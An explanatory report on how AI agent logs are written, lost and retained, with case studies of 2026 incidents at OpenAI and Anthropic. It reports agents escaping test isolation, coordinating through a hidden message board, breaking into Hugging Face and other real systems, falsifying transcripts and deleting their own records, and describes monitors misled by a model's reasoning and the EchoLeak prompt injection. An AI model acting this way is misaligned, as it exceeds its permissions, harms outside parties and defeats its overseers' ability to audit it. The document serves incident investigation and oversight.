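# Retention, overflow and loss in the logs used to audit AI systems

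## What records does an AI system leave, and where can they be lost?

A log is a file or database in which software records events as they happen. Each entry, called a record, describes one event, such as a prompt sent to a model, the model's answer, or a call to another program. Developers of AI systems keep logs mostly to find faults and bill customers, as other developers do. When a system causes harm or behaves unexpectedly, the same logs become the main evidence of what happened. Lawmakers have begun to require them. Article 12 of the EU AI Act, for example, requires that high-risk systems allow the automatic recording of events.

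An AI system's records are spread across several logs. Some are kept by the provider (the organisation that supplies the system), some by the deployer (the organisation that uses it under its own authority), and some by outside companies whose services the system calls. Any of these logs can lose records while the others stay complete. The problem is worst with agents, which are AI models that use software tools to do things like send email, edit files and query databases. Investigators have to account for what an agent did as well as what it said, and its actions leave traces on many machines.

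### What one request leaves behind

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) follows a small job through an agent. A user asks for next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. The message first reaches a gateway, a program that all incoming and outgoing traffic must pass through, and the gateway checks that this user may talk to the agent. The agent program, also called the harness, then gathers the chat so far, the user's stored location, and descriptions of the weather and spreadsheet tools, and sends them to the model as a prompt. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request to run the weather tool. The agent program runs the tool, adds the result to the list of messages and sends the whole list back to the model. This loop continues until the spreadsheet is finished, and the user gets a short reply.

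The provider can keep the prompts and outputs. The agent program resends the growing list at every turn, so the last prompt of a run contains nearly everything that came before it. OpenAI, the provider of the GPT models, stores prompts and responses in what it calls abuse monitoring logs, along with the results from its safety classifiers, automatic filters that score text for signs of misuse. OpenAI leaves the content out of those logs for customers with zero data retention, a contract term under which a provider does not store a customer's prompts and outputs after answering.

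Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, but the customer can read much less of it than the provider can. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers who use the company's Claude models, explains that no setting returns the raw reasoning. The customer can receive a summary written by a different model, but on the newer models the summary is blank unless the customer requests it. Anthropic also sends the full reasoning in encrypted form, which the customer's software can return on the next turn for Anthropic's servers to decrypt. A deployer that saves this field therefore has the complete reasoning but cannot read it. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes much the same arrangement, with summaries on request, encrypted reasoning to pass back, and a count of the reasoning tokens (the fragments of words a model produces) that the customer paid for.

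The transcript is the ordered record of one run, written by the agent program. It contains inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where kept, written reasoning. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, stores its transcript in a plain text file in the user's home directory. Anthropic warns that anything that passes through a tool ends up in that file, including any password a command prints, and that only the operating system's file permissions protect it. An employer who wants these files has to collect them from the machines where they are stored. OpenAI gives employers on ChatGPT's Enterprise and Edu plans access to workspace logs and metadata through a separate Compliance Platform. The person who typed the request may see the least, because the agent's settings determine how much of the message list appears on the screen.

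The systems around the agent produce two more kinds of record. Monitoring software can emit spans, which are timed records of single operations, linked by a shared identifier. The weather service, like almost any server, adds a line to its own access log when the agent's call arrives. That line belongs to whoever runs the server, and OpenAI tells its customers that data they send to third-party tool servers falls under the retention policies of the companies that run them.

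The last record is the end state, the condition in which the run leaves the systems it touched. In this example, it is a spreadsheet containing seven days of weather data. The end state survives even if every log fails, but it holds only what nobody has since overwritten. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, recorded agent sessions in which later tasks corrected, reverted or deleted the work of earlier ones. The end state held no trace of 38 to 41 per cent of the actions. The task mix was designed to produce this effect, so the share may be lower in ordinary work.

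| Record | Who holds it | Who can usually read it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Provider | Provider's staff, within its policies; the customer only from its own copy |
| Safety-classifier verdicts | Provider | Provider's staff |
| Written reasoning | Provider in full; customer as a summary or in encrypted form | Provider's staff; customer at most the summary |
| Transcript | User or deployer, on the machine that ran the agent | Anyone with access to the file |
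| Spans | Deployer, in its monitoring system | Deployer's engineers |
| Gateway and server access logs | Whoever runs the gateway or server | That operator; everyone else has to ask |
| End state | Owner of the files, databases and mailboxes concerned | Anyone with access to them |

### One record from writing to deletion

The record of the tool call that saved the spreadsheet exists only if a programmer made the agent program write it, and programmers tend to think of the normal path first. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools often miss retries, fallbacks, approvals and handoffs between agents, or represent them weakly. Someone may also have turned logging off. Claude Code, for example, has a setting that stops it from saving transcripts.

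A record can contain too little detail to be useful. Nian and colleagues give the example of a log that notes a call to a database but omits the query and the data returned, so an auditor can't tell what the call was for or what it produced. Truncation, which cuts a record short when it exceeds a size limit, has a similar effect on the longest prompts and tool results. With sampling, the software stores only a chosen fraction of records or sessions, usually to save money.

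Storing a record takes time, so logging software commonly puts it in a queue in memory and lets the agent carry on. If records arrive faster than the software can store them, the queue can fill up and the software then discards records, which is called overflow. A crash also destroys any records still in the queue. Designers have to decide whether the system should keep running unrecorded when logging fails altogether (fail-open) or stop (fail-closed), which protects the evidence but causes an outage.

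The record then travels from the queue to a central store, generally in a batch with others. Theodoro built a test rig from standard monitoring components with every setting at its default, then killed and restarted the relay programs that carry records between machines. When a relay was down for longer than the sender kept retrying, the batch was lost. Another relay, which copied new lines from a server's access log, skipped the lines the server wrote while the relay was down. No attacker was involved, and no code in the rig discarded records on purpose. Because Theodoro caused the failures, the experiment does not measure how often relays fail in real deployments, but it shows that ordinary software can lose records in these ways when they do.

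Stored logs are often rotated, meaning that the software closes a full log file and starts a new one, usually deleting the oldest file to make room. How far back the log reaches then depends on how busy the system has been. Tail deletion removes the newest records, which are the ones an intruder or a worried employee would most want to erase. The agent may also delete records. Theodoro cites research in which agents deleted records of their own runs, sometimes on request and sometimes unprompted, where deletion raised their reward.

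Older records are often moved to cheaper storage, and some can be lost in the move. In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Zhao (2026) describes an invented case in which a storage migration loses one hour of an approvals log. An email went out during that hour, and nobody can establish whether a person had approved it. Zhao says the auditor should report the email as undecidable and the lost hour as a separate failing. Reporting the email as unapproved would be wrong, because a missing record doesn't show that approval was never given.

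Finally, an organisation may delete a record when its retention period, the time it is scheduled to be kept, ends. This period is commonly 30 days. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days by default, Anthropic's standard period for commercial Claude Code customers is also 30 days, and Claude Code deletes its local transcripts after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. A legal hold, a duty to suspend scheduled deletion because the records may be evidence, can prevent this loss if someone imposes it while the records still exist.

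### Debugging logs and audit records

Most of the logs described so far exist to help engineers, who can usually look for a bug by running the program again with more logging turned on. An investigator can't repeat the run that did the damage, so the records of that run must already include the details an engineer could collect on a second run.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, distinguishes debugging logs from audit records. A debugging log is free or loosely structured text that each piece of code emits as its programmer saw fit, with no guarantee that it is complete or unaltered. An audit record is evidence for someone who was not there. It follows a fixed schema, reveals later tampering and can be understood even when the records around it are gone. It also shows whose authority the agent acted under, which rule permitted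 the action and whether the decision took effect. Tallam also requires that a reader be able to tell whether a record is missing or no action occurred, which ordinary logs almost never allow. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), also a proposed design, treats logs as mere outputs of an implementation but attaches duties of retention, access and integrity to audit records.

*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that a tool history may prove that an agent sent a message without showing which request authorised the recipient or whether the message contained private data. *Defensible Design for OpenClaw* (2026), a paper on securing a popular open-source agent, says traces should make it possible to determine what the agent saw, how it reached its decision, what authority it used and which outside component influenced the result. Without such traces, an attack through instructions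 hidden in a web page looks much like an ordinary mistake by the model.

Nian and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that emails a customer. The log records the customer lookup and the email, but not the agent's earlier attempt to send a different email, the policy check that blocked it, or the person's approval of the second version. Without those steps, an auditor cannot tell a clean run from an attempt to get round the policy. They also prove that nobody can check a rule that depends on a field the log format lacks, however many events the log contains.

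Tallam calls audit records in the proposed architecture "complete by construction" because one component decides on every action and writes a record each time. This is true only of actions that pass through that component. If an agent reaches the mail server by another route, the component does not record it.

### Integrity and completeness

Security engineers have good methods for protecting a log's integrity, which means that nobody has altered the stored records. They can sign the log and link its entries in a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before, so that later edits are visible. Completeness is a different property. A log is complete if every event that should have a record got one and the record is still there. Zhao notes that financial auditors have long tested separately whether the recorded events took place and whether every event is in the books.

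Zhao's invented case shows that a log can contain only authentic entries and still not be a complete record. A firm requires a person to approve every outgoing email with an attachment. Its agent keeps a signed, hash-chained log, which lists three such emails, and every signature and link is valid. The mail gateway, which other staff run, recorded four, and no approval exists for the fourth. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed its log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account.

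If an agent that may send only approved emails sends three approved ones and then an unapproved fourth without recording it, its log is identical to the one it would have left had it stopped after three. No method that relies on the log alone can tell which happened. Zhao proves from this that showing the agent kept the rule takes more evidence than showing it broke the rule. One authentic record of an email that isn't on a complete list of approvals is enough to show a violation. To show compliance, the auditor also needs evidence that no email is missing from the records.

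In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an unmodified copy of SWE-agent, a widely used research program for fixing software. SWE-agent accepts one tool call at a time. When a model sent three in one reply, the program rejected the reply, asked for a single call, and saved a transcript that contained neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 transcripts lacked tool calls that the model had made, but contained nothing false or visibly out of place. In a separate test, Dai and colleagues gave another coding agent a hash chain over its own transcript, then made it leave out a model reply in 14 runs and invent a sentence in 14 more. All 28 transcripts still passed the hash chain's verification.

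Dai and colleagues found that 33 of the 365 unaltered transcripts they checked were misleading, nearly all of them from SWE-agent. A reader cannot tell which transcripts are misleading by reading them. The researchers found the gaps because their test environment kept a second record of the traffic outside the agent program, whereas in all sixteen agent frameworks they audited, only the agent program wrote its record. The model provider's copy could serve as a second record of traffic with the model, unless the deployer has zero data retention. In the runs on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the provider's copy matched the outside record byte for byte.

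## What do investigators need from the records after an incident?

After an incident, investigators have to establish what an AI system did and then why. Establishing why usually takes more records. Investigators can confirm from an agent's outbox that it emailed a private file to a stranger, but they need other records to find out why. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each had to explain why their agents had broken into other organisations' computers. Both companies had kept extensive records but had trouble finding the relevant parts.

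### Which records explain which causes

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) start with the possible causes of an incident and identify the records that would reveal each one. They borrow this method from aviation and other safety-critical industries, where investigators treat an accident as the result of a chain of events that may begin with an organisation's habits and end with one person's error.

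Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of incidents into three groups. System factors are in place before the agent starts work, and include its training data, training methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and scaffolding (the agent program). Contextual factors belong to the particular job, such as a vague request, a broken tool or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent does with its inputs, such as overlooking something, misunderstanding it, choosing a bad course of action or carrying out a good one badly. They use "cognitive" to describe behaviour, and do not assume that an agent thinks as a person does.

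One example is a coding assistant that has to add payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and duplicate it, or miss the requirement to bill subscribers every month. It might also build its own card form when a safer ready-made one is available, or forget to handle errors. If a payment fails, neither the customer who complains nor a developer who has only the complaint can tell which of these mistakes was made.

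The table condenses their list of records and adds a sample question for each.

| What to keep | Causes it can reveal | A question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt and scaffolding logs | System | Did a filter let a malicious instruction through? |
| User prompts, web pages and other material the agent read | Contextual | Was the request ambiguous? |
| Written reasoning, outputs and actions | All three | At which step did the agent go wrong? |
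| Timestamps and identifiers for user, session and model | All three | Which events belong together, and in what order? |
| System documentation and change logs | System | Did a recent update introduce the fault? |
| Tool versions, permissions, state and errors | Contextual | What could the agent reach through this tool, and did the tool work? |
| Model version, settings and access to the model itself | All three, by running it again | Does the same thing happen under the same conditions? |

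The first four rows make up the activity log. Ezell and colleagues want one for every component that handles text on its way to or from the model, because a log of the model alone can't show that a filter in front of it failed.

System documentation can help investigators identify causes that transcripts don't reveal. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users excessively. The company later suspected that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, had combined to cause the problem. An investigator could read thousands of the resulting conversations without learning this, but a change log would at least list the changes that might have caused it.

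Tool information includes the state of a tool before, during and after the agent used it (the contents of a shopping basket, for instance) and how the agent got access to it. Activity logs don't capture all of this. For example, if a web-browsing agent's log consists of screenshots, the log may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a site's data-collection policy in an earlier session.

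Much of this material is private, so Ezell and colleagues separate what a company should put in an incident report from what it should keep in case investigators ask. The report can contain redacted logs, the model version and links to public documentation. The company should keep the complete logs for a default period, and longer if an investigation begins. The default period could be longer for agents that can do more damage, for example by spending a user's money. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible for customers with zero data retention.

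They apply the scheme to EchoLeak, a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot in 2025. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public advisories show that the scaffolding blocked neither the incoming instructions nor the outgoing data, but not whether the model mistook the instructions for a request from its user or recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, an investigator would need the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning. The investigator would also need the change log to judge whether Microsoft's fix was adequate.

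Ezell and colleagues had only public information, so EchoLeak illustrates their framework but doesn't really test it. The 2026 incidents are a better test because investigators had access to the private records.

### Signs in OpenAI's records before July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, an evaluation of whether a model can exploit vulnerabilities in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. They found a way to leave messages for one another on Artifactory, a server that supplied them all with software packages, and then found a way onto the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI, the agents were trying to pass the evaluation, which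 included tasks that may have been impossible.

In its technical report on the incident, published on 26 August, OpenAI lists earlier signs and concedes that some of them could have triggered a response sooner. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run that was using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

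Late on 4 July the agents' traffic brought the server down. The next day responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that suggested an administrator-level compromise. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. OpenAI then built a replacement and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

Preserving the storage was good practice, since a rebuild can easily destroy the evidence of why it was necessary. OpenAI's timeline goes back to 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to the old server, though the company does not say which entries came from the preserved copy. OpenAI acknowledges that when the storage was preserved, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or what the traffic between agents meant.

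The agents' written reasoning contained warning signs too. OpenAI had systems for monitoring such reasoning but used them mainly on its internal coding agents, not on research runs like these. It estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### How two companies found that they had one incident

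Hugging Face announced a security incident on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company, as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July one of OpenAI's security tools flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems. At first, there was no sign that this was connected to the Hugging Face incident.

The link came from matching details in the two companies' records. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files preserved from an outside storage account that the agents had used as a staging area. OpenAI warned Hugging Face, which replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the same storage account and the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

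Before Hugging Face and OpenAI connected their inquiries, each company held only part of the evidence. Hugging Face had a record of the actions, and OpenAI had the transcripts of the agents that took them. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* cites a forensic analysis in which Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping identifiers so that investigators can place events in context. Here the identifiers served a more basic purpose by showing that the two inquiries concerned the same event. This was possible because both companies had kept them in a form the other could recognise. Masking credentials and account names, as many organisations do in their logs for sound security reasons, would have made the match harder.

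### What the outside investigators received

OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, working under contract to METR, spent six days at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their findings and the evidence behind them.

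The researchers had two main sources. The first was a copy of the message board, with about 1.2 million entries. Most were fragments of files, and after reassembling what they could, the researchers had over 70,000 separate messages and files. The second was a set of about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full written reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. Roughly 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

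The message board and the agents' transcripts were much more useful together. Messages were terse and full of private abbreviations, and often made sense only beside the transcript of the agent that wrote them. The transcripts did not show which other agents had read a message and acted on it. By tracing messages to their writers and readers, the researchers could follow projects involving hundreds of agents.

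The researchers had to rebuild the order of events themselves. Each transcript had an approximate start and end time but no timestamps for individual actions, and OpenAI told them it could not reconstruct these with the time and computing power available. So they looked for moments when an agent had happened to learn the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date. They estimated the times of the actions between those moments by assuming that each step took equally long.

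OpenAI tested the method by hiding known times and predicting them from their neighbours. Over about 139,000 trials, the median error was 12 seconds, 99.8 per cent of the estimates fell within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours out. These figures somewhat overstate the method's accuracy, because known times tend to cluster. OpenAI also looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimated times among them were right to within a few minutes. This check showed that exact times still existed for at least some actions, although they were impractical to retrieve for the whole set.

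### Why the investigators went back twice

OpenAI had planned a single visit, from 29 to 31 July. The researchers started with about 80 transcripts, asked for more and received about 200. They got the complete copy of the message board late on the final day. In their first draft, they wrote that they couldn't draw confident conclusions because they didn't know how OpenAI had assembled the datasets or how much was missing.

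On 3 August they sent OpenAI a proposal for a broader set of data. They also offered to proceed with the data they had, as long as they could describe its gaps. OpenAI chose the second option because assembling the broader set would have taken much longer. It invited them back to ask questions and continue their analysis.

During the second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers measured the gap by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and searching the transcripts for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the messages concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the researchers could find the writers of only three. A more detailed search by OpenAI raised that to six. OpenAI then repeated the test on about 300 messages clearly about the attack and traced 25 per cent of them. Most of the relevant activity was therefore in transcripts that the researchers had not seen.

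The reason was that OpenAI had chosen the first 285 or so transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion, such as mentions of particular vulnerabilities or of Hugging Face's internal systems. A search like that finds the agents whose part in the attack investigators already understand. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 ExploitGym transcripts from the week of the incident that contained the message board's address. The researchers already had some of them.

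This changed the findings as well as the numbers. The researchers could now see nearly all the agents, so they could work out how the large joint projects had developed. Only on this third visit did they also learn that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts. All the cases they found were small and obvious, but they can't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI, however, states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two statements appear to conflict, though they may refer to different runs or different copies of the log.

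### What was still missing

When Wijk and colleagues repeated their test on the larger set, they traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that had produced them, and six more to an agent in the set but not to a particular action. They found no writer for the last one. They conclude that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95 per cent of the activity on the board. "Well over" slightly overstates what the sample supports, because with one miss in 100, the true share of messages that can't be traced to these agents could be as high as about 5 per cent.

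They also conclude that the transcripts contain only a little over 90 per cent of what the agents did on the board, because most have small gaps. Some transcripts end too early. Three of the sampled messages appeared on the board between half an hour and three and a half hours after the likely writer's transcript had ended. Other gaps came from resets of the containers, the isolated environments in which the agents ran. A reset returned an agent to an earlier state and erased both the record of its recent work and its own memory of that work, but its messages stayed on the board. One agent later wrote in its reasoning that it had found messages from itself that it didn't remember sending. By a separate estimate, resets erased the record of 3 to 4 per cent of what the agents did after discovering the board.

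These holes are visible only because the board was a second record, which the agent program did not write. Dai and colleagues relied on the same principle when they caught misleading transcripts by recording traffic outside the agent program. OpenAI had its second record by accident, and its completeness was uncertain too. Agents also exchanged messages elsewhere on Artifactory, through an outside file-sharing service and in Hugging Face datasets. The agents' first board was in a different place and had been active for about five hours before the main one began. OpenAI estimates that the main board holds at least 95 per cent of the unsanctioned messages that passed through Artifactory, but the researchers did not check this figure carefully, and it excludes messages sent by other routes.

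The researchers also had to consider whether the agents had altered the board. OpenAI made its copy on 20 July, a week after agents gained administrator access to the server. The transcripts include attempts to edit or delete messages, none of which appears to have succeeded. But the researchers had no transcripts from 19 July, when agents again held administrator access. They think significant alteration is unlikely but can't rule it out.

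Three people could not read 1,300 transcripts of this length in six days, so they gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents used roughly $400,000 of computing credit, which OpenAI supplied free, and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. Wijk and colleagues report that one agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two datasets. An early search for deception missed the falsified transcripts, and a later search aimed at tampering still missed some cases the researchers knew about. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the researchers could not rule out that it had misled them, although they saw no sign of it.

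### The limits of METR's inquiry

METR had published a standard for such inquiries on 28 July, the day before the first visit began. According to The Decoder's report of the standard, outside investigators should be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, interview staff, and search the training data for earlier cases. They should also get complete transcripts or the environments needed to reconstruct events. For the deepest inquiries, METR would add experiments to see what changes when parts of the training data are removed. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggested that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner.

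METR's access at OpenAI was closer to the narrower kind. The researchers received nearly complete transcripts for the main period and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted. They could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. OpenAI limited the inquiry to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used in training since May and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The inquiry also did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether the safeguards worked or how well OpenAI handled its own investigation.

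In Ezell and colleagues' terms, the researchers had good evidence about context and the agents' mistakes, but very little about system factors. OpenAI investigated those itself by searching past training runs, and found that cheating and probing of systems outside the task had increased during runs that contributed to the research model. The METR team did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to check it, so the account of the training causes rests on OpenAI's own work.

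OpenAI could also redact anything not already public. The private version contained more than a hundred direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, and the researchers paraphrased some of the others. They state that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. METR took no payment for the work.

The most serious criticism of the arrangement comes from the researchers themselves. They write that some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They stand by their conclusions, describe OpenAI as very forthcoming and consider the inquiry an excellent precedent. But an investigator who needs the company's permission to return has a reason to be tactful, and readers can't tell from the published text where tact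 affected what was written.

### Transcripts that Anthropic had but did not find

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own records. Fortune (2026) reported on 31 July that Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have obtained internet access, and had found three incidents, the earliest from April. In each, Claude was attempting a hacking exercise against a fictional company and had been told in its instructions that there was no internet access. An error in the test environment had left a connection open, and Claude broke into real systems.

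The review missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Anthropic explained in September that it had relied on AI agents to search for the relevant transcripts because there were so many and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff noticed the omission in August while gathering material for METR. The missed transcripts contained a fourth incident, which had happened about seven months earlier, in January 2026, and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

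Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, more than 3,000 times as many as before. The wider set included many evaluations unrelated to hacking, as well as training environments and the logs of subagents (agents that other agents start). A first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2 per cent, to Claude for review. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or greater severity.

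This is only partly reassuring. A search that misses one such incident in four would still find all four known ones about a third of the time, so finding them is weak evidence that it missed few others. The result also depends on the first stage, because Claude never reviewed the other 98 per cent.

The January transcript was never lost, unlike the work that container resets erased at OpenAI. No search will recover the erased work, and investigators can only estimate its extent from other sources, as Wijk and colleagues did with the message board. A record that exists but has not been found can still turn up if someone searches more widely or labels the data better. Better logging and longer storage help against loss, but they don't help a company that can't tell which of its transcripts come from runs with internet access, and may make its search harder by giving it more transcripts to search.

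When a company announces that it has found three incidents, the public can't tell whether there were only three, whether the records of others are gone, or whether the search missed them. Scheduled deletion may also remove a missed record before anyone finds it. At both companies, the gap came to light because outsiders were due to examine the data. OpenAI's selection proved too narrow when METR's researchers tested it, and Anthropic found its missing set while preparing transcripts for them.

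### Reading the transcripts once found

A search can also reach the right transcript but miss the evidence in it. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors, which uses a Claude model to review transcripts after the event, would have caught the incident. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true. When Anthropic removed the written reasoning and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions.

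The reasoning had the opposite effect in another incident, in which an internal research model realised that it was attacking a real system, wrote this down and stopped. Anthropic thinks that its monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not described the harm. Ezell and colleagues list written reasoning as evidence for all three kinds of cause, but note that it does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Anthropic's results suggest that investigators should keep the reasoning and also examine the actions without it.

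Anthropic had made a similar mistake. On 30 July it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude had seemed to believe its targets were part of the exercise. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had written.

It changed its view after running the model again. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping model versions and settings for this purpose. Researchers restarted Mythos 5 from chosen points in the transcript, altered the evidence it saw and watched whether its actions changed. Stronger hints that the internet was real made the model more likely to admit possible harm, but did not clearly change what it did. Only an unambiguous statement that it was connected to a live public system stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

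In another test, Anthropic showed the results of the model's actions one at a time to fresh copies of Mythos 5. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results pointed to a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1 per cent of its actions. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that favoured carrying on. These experiments required the full transcript and a working copy of the same model, but METR's researchers at OpenAI had only the transcripts.

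Anthropic had to search its development records for causes in training. It found no single root cause, but it did find that it had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included exercises designed to teach the model to respect boundaries, such as accepting that a blocked task can't be done. Anthropic released the other version, partly because its employees found it more usable, a choice that the incident transcripts could not have revealed. It now considers that choice a mistake that probably made the model's behaviour worse.

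METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one it had with OpenAI. It covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information. It runs for eight weeks at first, and the two sides can extend it. Anthropic has also published the Mythos 5 transcript, so researchers without an agreement can check the company's interpretation of that incident.

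## How long are the records kept, and is that long enough?

Anthropic could find its January incident in August because it still had the transcript. If the session had come from a customer using Anthropic's API, which lets other companies' software call its models, Anthropic would normally have deleted its copy by early March. Most of the evidence about the 2026 incidents comes from internal test runs, and the companies had kept some of those transcripts for months. Providers keep customers' records for less time, on schedules they publish.

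### Retention at the main providers

Saved consumer chats can last for years. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* says that a saved chat stays in the account until the user deletes it, and that OpenAI then schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days. OpenAI may keep temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety reasons, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* describes the same rule for saved chats with Claude. If users let Anthropic train models on their chats, it may also keep a de-identified copy for up to five years, but that copy is little help in tracing what a particular user did.

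These rules let users control much of the evidence. Someone who used a chatbot to plan a fraud can delete the chat the same evening, and the provider will usually delete its copy within a month unless an automated system flagged it.

AI providers usually keep records from their business interfaces for 30 days. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives that figure for API prompts and outputs, and OpenAI's abuse monitoring logs have the same limit. *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025), a Microsoft employee's answer on the company's support forum, also gives up to 30 days for OpenAI's models on the Azure cloud. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* describes prompt logs for abuse monitoring that stay in the customer's own environment for up to 30 days.

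Some API features also store what OpenAI calls application state, the data a feature needs to continue a task. OpenAI keeps a stored conversation until the customer deletes it, but may keep the result of a background job for only about ten minutes. When a hosted container (a temporary computer on which a model can run code) expires, OpenAI deletes its files. If an agent did its work there, investigators may be unable to inspect the files it left.

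| Kind of data | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Saved consumer chats | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Business interface, by default | Up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs; application state varies by feature | Up to 30 days; longer for some services, such as file storage |
| Chats in workplace products | Administrators set the period on Enterprise and Edu plans; deleted chats go within 30 days | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
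| Flagged content | No fixed limit | Text up to 2 years; classifier scores up to 7 years |
| Zero data retention | No prompts or outputs, except images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material | No prompts or outputs, but not normally available for the most capable models |

Anthropic keeps records longer when its automated systems flag a breach of its usage policy. After two years, an investigator might still learn that a classifier had scored a conversation as dangerous, but could no longer check whether the classifier was right. OpenAI may keep abuse monitoring logs beyond 30 days if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. These exceptions preserve records that have already raised suspicion, so they do not cover kinds of misbehaviour that no classifier yet recognises.

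Under zero data retention, the provider stores no content, so even a prompt legal hold preserves nothing. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) explains that this is why a court order suspending the company's deletions that year did not affect customers with zero data retention.

Employers can also use the audit logs of their workplace software, which record who did what and when. Microsoft's standard audit log for its 365 products also covers the Copilot assistant. In October 2023 Microsoft raised that log's default retention period from 90 days to 180. The Copilot entries show that an employee used the assistant and which files it drew on, but they don't include the text of the conversation.

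OpenAI's API platform also has an audit log of administrative events, such as new users and changes to API keys. OpenAI states that zero data retention does not affect this log, which contains no prompts or answers. A company with zero data retention can therefore use the log to find out who changed a key, but it needs its own transcripts to learn what anyone did with the key.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

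On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention as a standard option for its most capable models. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* sets a 30-day retention period for all prompts and outputs on these models. The first covered models were Claude Mythos 5, available only to approved partners, and Claude Fable 5, a generally available version of the same underlying model with more safeguards. By November, *Covered Models* listed six models, up to Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2, and described the 30 days as a minimum.

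Anthropic's reason is that some attacks become visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping the model will answer one. A classifier that examines each request and then discards it can't detect the pattern across them. Anthropic gives espionage and data extortion campaigns as larger examples. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* quotes another example, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in a later one.

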